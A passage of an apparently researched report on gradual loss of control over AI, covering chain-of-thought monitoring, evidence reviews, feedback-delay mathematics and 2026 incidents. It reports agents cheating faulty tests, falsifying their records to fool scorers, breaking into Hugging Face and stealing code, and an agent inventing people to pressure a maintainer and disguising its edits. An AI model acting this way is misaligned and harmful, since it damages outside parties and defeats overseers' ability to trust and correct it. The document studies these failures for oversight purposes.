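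Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why people may not adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Users have to authorise an agent's actions rather than just judge the pages a search engine returns, and agents are changing too fast for people to adapt to any one version. The second reason is stronger, but the evidence about agents is still limited. It includes programmers' accounts of their own boredom and early measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, alongside older research on other kinds of automation. A better test would follow the same overseers for a year and count the errors they miss.

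The caseworkers who read only one draft in twenty have some justification. If 99 drafts in 100 are right, reading them all is a poor use of a skilled person's time, and carefully reading a sample would reveal any common error. The check becomes less reliable when caseworkers read the sample as routinely as they approved the drafts.

### Relying on AI to explain AI

People who cannot follow everything an agent does can read its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes while it works on a problem. Developers run automated monitors over this text to look for signs of trouble. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, identify five conditions for this to work:

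1. The model has to write its reasoning down in order to solve hard problems.
2. People can read what it writes.
3. The text matches the computation that the model actually performed.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour that shows up in the text.
5. A monitor with the text does better than one that sees only the model's actions.

The first condition has weakened. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model's chain of thought, and said the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still found its reasoning legible and informative.

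This is the most direct evidence that understanding is getting worse, since three competing developers reported it about their own products, but it is hard to check. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three publishes a full set of indicators covering all five conditions, although each indicator has been reported by at least one of them. The developers mostly use private tests, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements or compare companies. OpenAI drew much criticism for Astra's lower monitorability and released it anyway, which suggests that criticism alone will not make developers keep their models' reasoning readable.

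Developers can also damage the third condition by accident. If training penalises suspicious passages in the chain of thought, a model may learn to leave them out while still behaving the same way. The text then looks better but is less useful as evidence of what the model is doing, much like the police complaints in Christiano's story.

Researchers still disagree about how closely models' accounts of themselves match what they do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much models' explanations of their own decisions help an observer predict their behaviour. The explanations helped, and they contained information that the observer could not have worked out from the models' inputs and outputs alone, but some were highly misleading. The test used a structured classification task, which is far simpler than a week of agent work.

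*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that existing faithfulness tests do not suit such explanations. A model can give different answers to the same question, with different reasons, so it is unclear which reasons a test should check. Asking a model to explain its decision may also change the decision. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because explanations can be useful on average without being a basis for an overseer to trust the particular decision they must approve.

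AI agents that communicate mainly with one another may not write in a form people can read. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* reports that in January 2026 users registered more than 2.5 million agents on Moltbook, an AI-only social network, and that some of the agents stopped using English. Most of what they produced was worthless, but scientific agents that worked together in the same way could produce results that no scientist can read.

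### What tests of AI systems have established

Developers who distrust what a model writes can test how it behaves. In an October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that researchers associate with loss of control. They judged the evidence on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, such as deception rather than a memorised pattern. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

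Three of the researchers scored each study as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient on each kind. They rated the evidence "speculative" if any score was insufficient. Otherwise, they rated it "plausible" if the study had found for the property and "implausible" if it had found against it, adding "weakly" if most scores were doubtful and "highly" if most were reasonable. They then checked how the verdicts would change under stricter or more lenient scoring.

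| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting independently | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learning the wrong goal in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
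| Persuasion: changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in the training goal | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
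| Strategic deception: causing false beliefs to reach a goal | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The evidence for deception is the strongest, since it holds up under strict scoring. Situational awareness is the only property for which the verdict reverses. That uncertainty also makes the results for the other properties less certain, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

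No study scored "reasonable" on external validity. For the most dangerous abilities this may never change, because a responsible researcher cannot release a model onto strangers' computers to test whether it would spread. A weak verdict can therefore reflect restrictions on research as well as limits to what models can do. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably skewed the sample the other way, towards striking results.

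Tests also lag behind new models, because researchers need time to design, run and write up an experiment, others need more time to assess it, and developers spend far more on new abilities than on safety research. The review covers models available up to mid-2025. Even if the length of tasks that agents can complete had only kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown more than fourfold between then and the review's publication. Uuk and colleagues therefore offer their conclusion as a baseline for monitoring, not as an upper limit on the risk.

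They also used AI models to look for weaknesses in the studies. The models assigned no scores, but no strict protocol kept the scorers from seeing the models' comments before scoring. This is a mild and openly reported case of people relying on AI to assess AI.

The review left out passive loss of control, so all eight properties it covers are properties of AI systems. Even with perfect evidence, a similar review would have missed the caseworkers who stopped reading.

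### Prosperity and the labour share

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. Because they would not be losing money, they would have one less reason to investigate what was happening. People could also keep their formal authority, with voters still electing ministers and ministers still signing decisions, even though nobody in the ministry could have decided otherwise.

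In Christiano's story, looking prosperous is one of the easy goals that AI systems pursue, so income figures would be among the last places for trouble to appear. The division of income might be a better warning sign than the total, because workers' share should fall if AI systems were taking over work and the decisions that go with it.

In the United States, the official measure of workers' share of income, which covers nonfarm businesses, fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Corporate profits rose 9% in that quarter (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

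The business series stood at 63.9% in early 2000 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall since 2000 came before anyone used generative AI at work. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* lists weaker unions, the move of factory jobs abroad and automation among the causes, with AI as a possible addition. The total doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused, but someone who already believed that people were losing control of AI could easily read these figures as confirmation.

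The labour share could also stay level while people lost control. A bank that kept all its staff and had them sign whatever its AI agents decided would pay the same wages as before. The invented welfare office would not appear in the business series, because it is part of the government.

### What could be measured

A better indicator would change for fewer reasons. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several such indicators for human oversight. An organisation could record whether reviewers spend less time on each review while approving just as much, whether they overrule the agent less often as they tire, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes are higher.

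Each of these also has an innocent explanation. Caseworkers might overrule fewer drafts because the drafts have improved. Planting known errors avoids this problem, because the planted errors stay equally bad however good the agent becomes. Suppose the welfare office slips 100 wrong drafts into the pile and the caseworkers catch 60. Their true detection rate is then probably between 50% and 70%. If it was 90% two years earlier, on errors of the same difficulty, the office has learned that its caseworkers now catch a smaller share of errors, which the director could not have learned from average payments. The method works only for errors that somebody thought to plant, and these might not have included a misreading of seasonal earnings.

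Regularly working without AI would test whether the organisation could still do the job. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such exercises to preserve skills, but the results would also show how much skill had already been lost.

For the AI systems, Davies and Bearman propose one indicator for each of their five conditions. Developers would give qualified outsiders access to the model's raw reasoning and relevant design details. They would also publish scores for the reasoning's readability and faithfulness, the proportion of harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much reading the reasoning improves on watching actions alone.

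The tools for a whole society are much cruder. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as a conceptual shorthand, and offers no way to measure it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats three research priorities from Jan Kulveit and colleagues' work on gradual disempowerment: distinguishing helpful AI assistance from the displacement of human influence, finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically weakened, and measuring which remedies work. The paper suggests studies that follow the same institutions over time. A fall in detection from 90% to 60% is clearly bad, but without a known threshold nobody can tell how close it brings the office to losing control.

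Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring oversight is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff. The measurements can also improve without oversight improving, as with the proxies Christiano describes. If a manager has to report long review times, staff will learn to leave the review window open while they do something else.

### AI as an inspector

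AI could also make institutions easier to inspect. Human officials leave much of their reasoning unwritten, and no auditor has time to reread every file. An AI agent can record each step it takes. A separate AI system could read all 2,000 of the welfare office's weekly decisions, sort them by kind of claimant and flag the seasonal workers in the first month. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies, such as comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions.

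This is a good reply to the claim that large systems must become incomprehensible. It helps most with the problem of volume, because the inspector does not tire, and less with bad proxies, because somebody still has to tell the inspector what to look for.

It also depends on several things outside the technology. The inspecting system has to be running. OpenAI said that its monitor would probably have caught the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, but according to Davies and Bearman it was not running at the time. Inspectors outside the organisation need the raw records, because an agent's own summary may conceal its failures. The inspecting system also should not share the blind spots of the system it inspects, which is hard to ensure if both come from the same developer and the same training. Christiano raises this objection to automated searches for influence-seeking systems.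 It applies most strongly to AI that works against its overseers, because a system that merely misreads seasonal earnings has no reason to hide the mistake.

Finally, some people must still be able to check a sample of the inspector's findings by hand, and someone with authority must act on them. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each. But organisations usually adopt agents to get more work done with fewer people.

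## How delay in feedback limits correction

Feedback delay is the time from the start of a failure until a correction takes effect. It includes the time needed to notice the failure, understand it, decide what to do and act. In the invented welfare office, nearly all of the delay was the fourteen months before anyone noticed the wrong payments, which the director could then stop in a day.

A long delay in feedback lets the harm continue, and a correction based on old information may no longer fit the problem by the time it is made.

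### Sensing, deciding and intervening

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly than the Safety Report does. People are in control, by its definition, if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. AI systems far below superintelligence can therefore already cause people to lose some control, even if the systems gain none themselves.

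Achieving a goal takes a control loop of three steps: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. The loop then starts again, and the next round of sensing includes the effects of the last intervention. A thermostat does this with a room, and a government does it with an economy. Delay can enter at each step:

- Sensing is late when people rely on lagging indicators, which confirm past trends. A political party that trusts a poll from months ago may skip a district where a scandal has since cost it the lead.
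- Deciding is late when people face too much information and too many options. A paramedic who finds several critically injured patients may hesitate over whom to treat first.
- Intervening is late when the right action takes time to arrive. A doctor may choose the right antibiotic, but the infection spreads before the patient gets it.

Understanding comes between sensing and deciding. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem from cybernetics, by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, that a good regulator must have a good model of what it regulates. A director who knows that payments are wrong without knowing why can switch the agents off but cannot repair them.

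Correcting a misbehaving AI agent often involves several organisations. A customer notices the problem, the developer works out the cause, a regulator decides whether other customers are at risk, and each customer installs the repair. Every handover adds delay, even if each organisation works quickly.

### Having enough different responses

A fast feedback loop still fails if none of the available responses fits the problem. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses for the disturbances it meets. If an office faces twelve kinds of fault, each needing its own remedy, and has only three of those remedies, nine kinds will go uncorrected however early it notices them.

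Variety includes the strength and timing of the available responses. A heater that copes with ordinary winters may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year is useless however strong the heater is. Chin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to democracies, which may lose the ability to correct themselves if elections are too far apart and nobody can remove a leader in between.

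They also distinguish what a controller can do from what it will do. The director of the welfare office has the power to respond to any failure of the agents by switching them off, but because of the backlog, the director would in practice keep them off for only a few weeks.

AI can widen the gap between the disturbances people face and the responses available to them. It reduces those responses when staff lose their skills or their jobs, and it adds disturbances when, for example, people use it to flood courts with fabricated evidence or journals with fake papers.

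### How much a harm grows during the delay

A harm that doubles in time T grows during a feedback delay D by this factor:

growth factor = 2^(D/T)

The table compares a delay of 90 days with one half as long.

| Doubling time | Growth in 90 days | Growth in 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 30 days | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 week | about 7,400-fold | 86-fold |

When a harm grows exponentially, halving the delay before a response reduces the growth factor over that delay to its square root. This makes little difference for a harm that doubles once a year, so an institution can take three months to respond without allowing much more harm. But if a harm starts with one case and doubles every week, halving a three-month delay reduces the number of cases from about 7,400 to 86.

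The formula depends only on the total delay, so a committee deciding a day sooner helps as much as better monitoring that detects the problem a day sooner. The best place to start is therefore whichever delay is easiest to shorten.

Many harms grow steadily rather than doubling. In the welfare office, the same 3,000 people lost $200 each month, so the damage rose by $600,000 a month, and noticing after seven months would have halved the total. Doubling is more likely where each case causes further cases, as when agents copy one another or one compromised computer infects the next. Even then, growth slows once few targets remain.

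### A limit on steady correction

Suppose people don't want to shut a process down, only to keep its harm under control, and that they push back in proportion to the last size they observed. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback, has an equation for this:

x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − D)

Here x is the size of the harm, x′ is how fast it changes, a is the rate at which it grows without correction, and k is the strength of the correction. The growth rate a is ln 2 / T, or about 0.69/T, where T is the doubling time. The correction depends on x(t − D), the size of the harm one delay D earlier.

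Without a delay, correction works whenever its strength, k, is larger than the growth rate, a. With a delay, growth still outpaces the correction if k is smaller than a, but the correction can also fail if k is too large. In that case, people respond so strongly to old figures that they overshoot, then respond too strongly to the overshoot, and the swings get bigger.

The border between shrinking and growing swings is a wave of constant size. For a wave of frequency ω, the equation gives two conditions:

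a = k·cos(ωD)

ω = k·sin(ωD)

Dividing the second by the first gives tan(ωD) = ω/a. With θ written for ωD, this becomes:

tan(θ)/θ = 1/(aD)

For angles between zero and a quarter turn, tan(θ) is always larger than θ, so the left side is larger than 1. The right side can match it only if aD is below 1. If aD is 1 or more, there is no range of k between too weak and too strong, and the harm escapes at every strength. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, derive the same threshold. In terms of the doubling time, it is:

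D < T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44·T

People can steadily correct a growing harm only if it grows less than about 2.7-fold during the delay in feedback. With a delay of 90 days, the harm's doubling time would therefore have to be longer than about 62 days. People could correct a harm that doubles once a year, but not one that doubles every 30 days.

For a particular k, the longest tolerable delay is arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²), which gets shorter as the correction gets stronger:

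| Strength of correction | Longest tolerable delay | If the harm doubles every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the growth rate | 1.35·T | 41 days |
| 2 times the growth rate | 0.87·T | 26 days |
| 5 times the growth rate | 0.40·T | 12 days |

Weak correction can still work with the longest delay, but it works slowly. If a harm doubles every 30 days and correction acts at 1.1 times the growth rate, the harm would take 300 days to halve even with no delay.

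More elaborate rules can tolerate longer delays, for instance by responding to how fast the harm is changing as well as to its size. But Middleton and Miller (2007) proved in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* that when a process grows exponentially if left alone, no fixed linear rule can tolerate delays beyond a certain length if it must also work at every shorter delay, including zero. Rules that vary over time can exceed this limit.

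People who can and will stop the whole process also avoid this limit, which is why stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. The delay then determines only how much harm occurs before they stop it. Being able to do without a system for a while is therefore very valuable, and the welfare office had lost that ability.

The equation illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast. Nobody has measured a or k for a loss of control over AI. Institutions also rarely correct a problem in smooth proportion to its size, and may instead ignore it for two years and then impose a ban within a week.

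### Correcting too strongly

Delay can cause trouble even when a problem would not grow by itself. In their textbook *Feedback Systems* (2008), Åström and Murray warn that feedback can cause "oscillations or even runaway behavior". The simplest equation that shows this leaves out the growth term:

x′(t) = −k·x(t − D)

Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, uses elementary mathematics to derive two thresholds for kD. If kD is at most 1/e, about 0.37, x can return to its target without overshooting. Between 0.37 and π/2, about 1.57, x overshoots and oscillates, but the oscillations die out, whereas above 1.57 they grow.

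Suppose the welfare office wants no more than 5,000 claims waiting and has had 6,000 for some time. The director gets figures that are three months old and moves staff so that the queue shrinks each month by 60% of the reported excess. For the first three months the figures show an excess of 1,000, so the queue shrinks by 600 a month and ends up 800 below the target. The reports still show too many claims, so the queue keeps shrinking until it is 1,300 below the target. By then the director has far too many people on claims, and starts moving them away only when the reports show that the queue is below the target. About ten months after the start, the queue is nearly 1,600 above the target, which is worse than when the director first acted.

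A director who removed only 12% of the reported excess each month would have a queue about 350 above the target after six months, and the queue would never fall below the target. Gentle correction works better here because the figures are old. If they arrived sooner, the director could correct more strongly.

The same equation applies to living things. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) uses it for the angle of a growing root and finds that the swings stop dying out when kD reaches π/2. One full swing then takes four times the delay. Wang notes that studies of houseflies and beetles chasing a target found the lower threshold, where x settles fastest without overshooting.

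Rules for AI could swing in a similar way. A government that reacts to last year's incidents might impose strict limits just after developers have fixed the fault, then relax them because reports have improved, even as a new fault spreads. With a one-year delay, the pattern would repeat about every four years, slowly enough that people might mistake each swing for a change in political mood.

### How far understanding can replace speed

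The limit of 1.44 doubling times assumes that people treat old figures as if they were current. If they understand the process, they can work out the present size from the old one:

present size = 2^(D/T) × last observed size − effect of corrections made since

Suppose a harm doubles every 30 days and the latest figures, which are 90 days old, show 100 cases. If nobody has intervened since, there are now about 800 cases, and people can respond to that estimate instead of the old figure. If the estimate is perfect, the equation becomes x′(t) = (a − k)·x(t), which no longer contains the delay, so any k larger than a again makes the harm shrink.

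Kunisch and Rodrigues use prediction to compensate for the delay between a decision and its effect in processes such as the spread of heat through a material. The controller estimates the present state from a few sensors, then predicts what the state will be when its action takes effect. *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022) points out that the classical version of this method, the Smith predictor, cannot stabilise a process that is unstable on its own.

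Understanding a harm can therefore only partly make up for slow feedback, because small errors in people's model of the harm grow during the delay. These errors grow faster when the harm is fast, which is also when prediction is most needed. If the harm in the example actually doubles every 25 days, there are about 1,210 cases after 90 days, and the prediction of 800 misses a third of them. If a harm doubles in ten months but people think it takes a year, the same delay produces 123 cases instead of the predicted 119.

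A second restriction remains even with a perfect model, because no model predicts random disturbances. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, gives a lower bound on how much a controller must amplify some disturbances if the process grows at rate a and the delay is D:

worst amplification ≥ e^(aD) = 2^(D/T)

During a 90-day delay in feedback, harm grows by a factor of about 1.2 if it doubles every year and about 7,400 if it doubles every week. With weekly doubling, a tiny error in the figures could lead to an enormous error in the response.

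Anyone can test how delay limits correction by balancing a stick on one hand. In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, Leong and Doyle (2016) use a typical human delay of 0.3 seconds between seeing and moving. Their formula gives a minimum amplification of about 2.6 for a stick with an effective length of one metre, and about 6.7 for a quarter of a metre. The shorter stick is harder to balance because it falls faster. These minimums apply however the brain uses the information.

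The bound also depends on where the person looks, and is lowest for someone who watches a point near the top of the stick. A lower point can seem to stand still while the stick is moving, so watching it makes balancing harder even if the person reacts just as fast. The director who watched average payments had a similar problem.

The bound also makes it unwise to work close to the theoretical limit. In his example of balancing a pendulum, Åström requires aD to be below 0.33, so the delay must be less than about half the doubling time. A person with a lag of 0.07 seconds could then balance a pendulum longer than half a metre, and a camera system with a lag of 0.02 seconds could balance one of four centimetres.

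Good predictions are hard to make for AI systems because each new release can change how fast a problem grows and how the system responds to correction. A system that works against its overseers may also behave differently once it detects their response, so its past behaviour is a poor guide. Prediction is more promising against passive loss of control, where people's habits change slowly. An office that knows its detection rate has been falling by 15 percentage points a year can plan for next year's rate without waiting to measure it.

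### Releases, audits, budgets and elections

Institutions make many of their decisions at fixed intervals, so part of the delay is the wait for the next decision. The table uses assumed intervals of three months for a developer's major model releases, one year for audits and budgets, and four years for elections. The last column applies the limit of 1.44 doubling times, with the interval taken as the whole delay.

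| Cycle | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Fastest doubling it could keep up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model release | 4 | 20 | 80 | about 2 months |
| Audit | 1 | 5 | 20 | about 8 months |
| Budget | 1 | 5 | 20 | about 8 months |
| Election | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 5 | almost 3 years |

The last column is optimistic because it excludes the time needed to understand the problem and carry out a remedy. If an audit takes three months to write up and funding takes another six, the longest delay grows from 12 months to 21. The harm would then have to double more slowly than about once every 15 months.

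If control is lost over one year, there is time for only one audit. Auditors might find the fault, but they could not check later whether the remedy worked. Five years would allow several attempts at correction, although voters may get only one chance to change the government. Over twenty years, institutions could replace failed remedies several times. If the loss is that slow and someone recognises it, this supports people who expect correction to work, such as Narayanan and Kapoor.

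If the number of decisions handed over to AI systems grew as fast as frontier AI companies' revenue did in early 2026, it would increase eightfold between yearly audits. The pace is probably much slower in public administration, and yearly audits might be frequent enough there.

Unlike the other cycles, model releases can cause faults as well as repair them. If there are four releases a year, a yearly audit may describe a model that most customers no longer use. Auditors could avoid this by checking at each release, or by testing the staff and procedures around the model, which change more slowly.

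People don't have to wait out these intervals in an emergency. A company can withdraw a model overnight, and a parliament can meet in special session. But somebody first has to declare an emergency, and if control is lost gradually, the situation may never look like one on any particular day.

### People who take back control from a machine

People need time to act even after they have decided to, especially if a machine has been doing the work. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over the steering from a car that was driving itself at 70 miles an hour, when there was no emergency. The participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and generally took longer if they had been busy with another task. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

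When a car's automation switches off, drivers can take hold of the wheel before they can steer steadily. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the switch before their steering was stable. A designer who measured only how soon drivers touched the wheel would think they had regained control much earlier than they had.

These drivers already knew how to drive and had been passengers only briefly, whereas the welfare office would have to recruit new caseworkers and train them for perhaps two years. The simulator studies make it doubtful that a person formally on standby can take charge at once, though they cannot show how long an institution would take.

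More time does not help people who misunderstand the situation. Chin and colleagues use the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example of failed sensing. Ice crystals blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots took over the controls within seconds and had about four minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, but they never recognised that it had stalled.

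### When quick feedback fails

Machines can also detect a hazard quickly and still respond wrongly. In 2018 an automated Uber test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her as she crossed a road in Arizona. Its software failed to classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path.

Among AI agents, a correction can be fast and correct and still do too little. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating spreads. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

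When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

In one experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and it gave its verdicts before the next agent saw the record. Despite this fast and accurate detection, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who saw the reviewed cheats went on to cheat.

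Vaid's conclusion that rejection offers little protection is a little too strong, since 34% is far below 94%, although the two figures come from different experiments. But 34% is still about five times the rate among agents working alone, so the reviewer did not restore normal behaviour.

Agents probably copy a cheat for two reasons. An "accepted" label works like permission, and the code shows them a method that passes when every honest solution fails. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves the method in the record for other agents to copy. Chin and colleagues call this kind of failure ineffective placement, meaning that a sound safeguard is in the wrong place. Removing rejected code from the record might work better, but Vaid has not yet tested this.

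The experiments also provide good evidence that warning a team before a cheat is approved works much better than reversing the approval afterwards. When an honest agent warned the team in its chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat carried no label, but 82% did if the record already listed it as accepted. In a separate experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

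Vaid then placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, doubling about every two rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%. A monthly review would come much too late in a system that completes several rounds an hour.

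The spread also had limits, since all 3,055 agents followed the rules when the networks moved on to a second problem. In another experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on their next problem, compared with 32% of agents who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents may therefore be an easy way to contain this kind of cheating, at least where the notes do not lead the new agent to cheat.

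All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and about four fifths of the agents used the same OpenAI model. Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So how quickly an organisation has to correct its agents depends partly on which models they use.

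## How quickly the incidents of 2025 and 2026 were noticed, stopped and acted on

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' computers while being tested for hacking ability. In another test, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines AI models, agents tried to trick strangers into running malicious code. The dates of these incidents show how long people take to notice a failure, understand it and stop it.

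None of the incidents was a loss of control as the Safety Report defines it, because people regained control easily once they tried. The break-ins were sudden and lasted days at most, and in most of the tests people had deliberately switched off safeguards that protect the public versions of the models. The incidents are good evidence of how people respond to an alarm, but only weak evidence about a gradual loss of control that raises no alarm.

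The table covers 2026 because the record for 2025 is thinner. Jason Lemkin recovered the database that Replit's agent had deleted, and the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) involved people misusing AI rather than losing control of it.

| Incident | Began | Noticed | Stopped | Made public | Official response | Could not be undone |
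|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | By Hugging Face: time not published. By OpenAI: 20 July | 13 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face went to the FBI; EU investigation planned | Agents copied private code and data |
| Anthropic, one case | January | August | When the run ended | 9 September | EU investigation planned | Not published |
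| Anthropic, three cases | April or later | 24 July | When the runs ended | 30 July | EU investigation planned | Agents copied data, deleted records and spread malicious code to 15 computers |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | When the model stopped by itself | 18 September | Google informed federal authorities: date not published | Nothing, according to Google |
| Meta | Not published | Not published | Not published | 5 August | Senate letter, 7 August | Not published |
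| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Within an hour of the alert | 4 August | AISI is itself a government body | Agents sent deceptive messages to real people |

Where the dates are known, the organisations running the agents took between three days and about seven months to notice what the agents had done. Once the organisations decided to stop the agents, they did so within hours.

### The breach of Hugging Face

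Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. OpenAI's agents broke into it while looking for ways to score better on a hacking test. In its technical report, OpenAI describes warning signs from more than six weeks earlier.

Around 26 May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving notes for one another on a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the right test, but the staff on call advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of a software service inside OpenAI's research network. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and let testing resume on 7 July. Agents reached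 the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt service started.

People at OpenAI had noticed something each time. In May, what they noticed did not reach anyone who could act on it. In June, people had the facts and chose to continue, and in July they fixed one weakness but left others unfixed. Better alarms would not have shortened any of these delays. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

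The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This change suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

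When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about a second incident, this time involving agents inside its own network, and responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. In the meantime the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. While investigating the second incident, responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same attack.

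OpenAI might have found out later if its agents had kept quiet on 19 July. But Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, so its investigators could have made the connection themselves.

Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. It stopped training and running the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI therefore needed ten days to be sure it had switched everything off, even though it controlled every machine its model ran on.

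The two companies could replace passwords and rebuild machines, but they could not undo the copying of four private code repositories.

The defenders also used AI. Hugging Face's AI agents reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Hugging Face lost some time at the start because the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attackers' commands. The models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

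Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents also falsified parts of their own records, which any later review depends on. The team found this in roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked, always on a small scale, and the agents' written reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

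OpenAI asked the team to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The team's remit did not cover OpenAI's response or its planned repairs, so OpenAI is the only source for the dates of its delays. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* commented that this kind of investigation would fail in a real emergency. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data.

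### The AISI test

AISI caught its agents while they were still running. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

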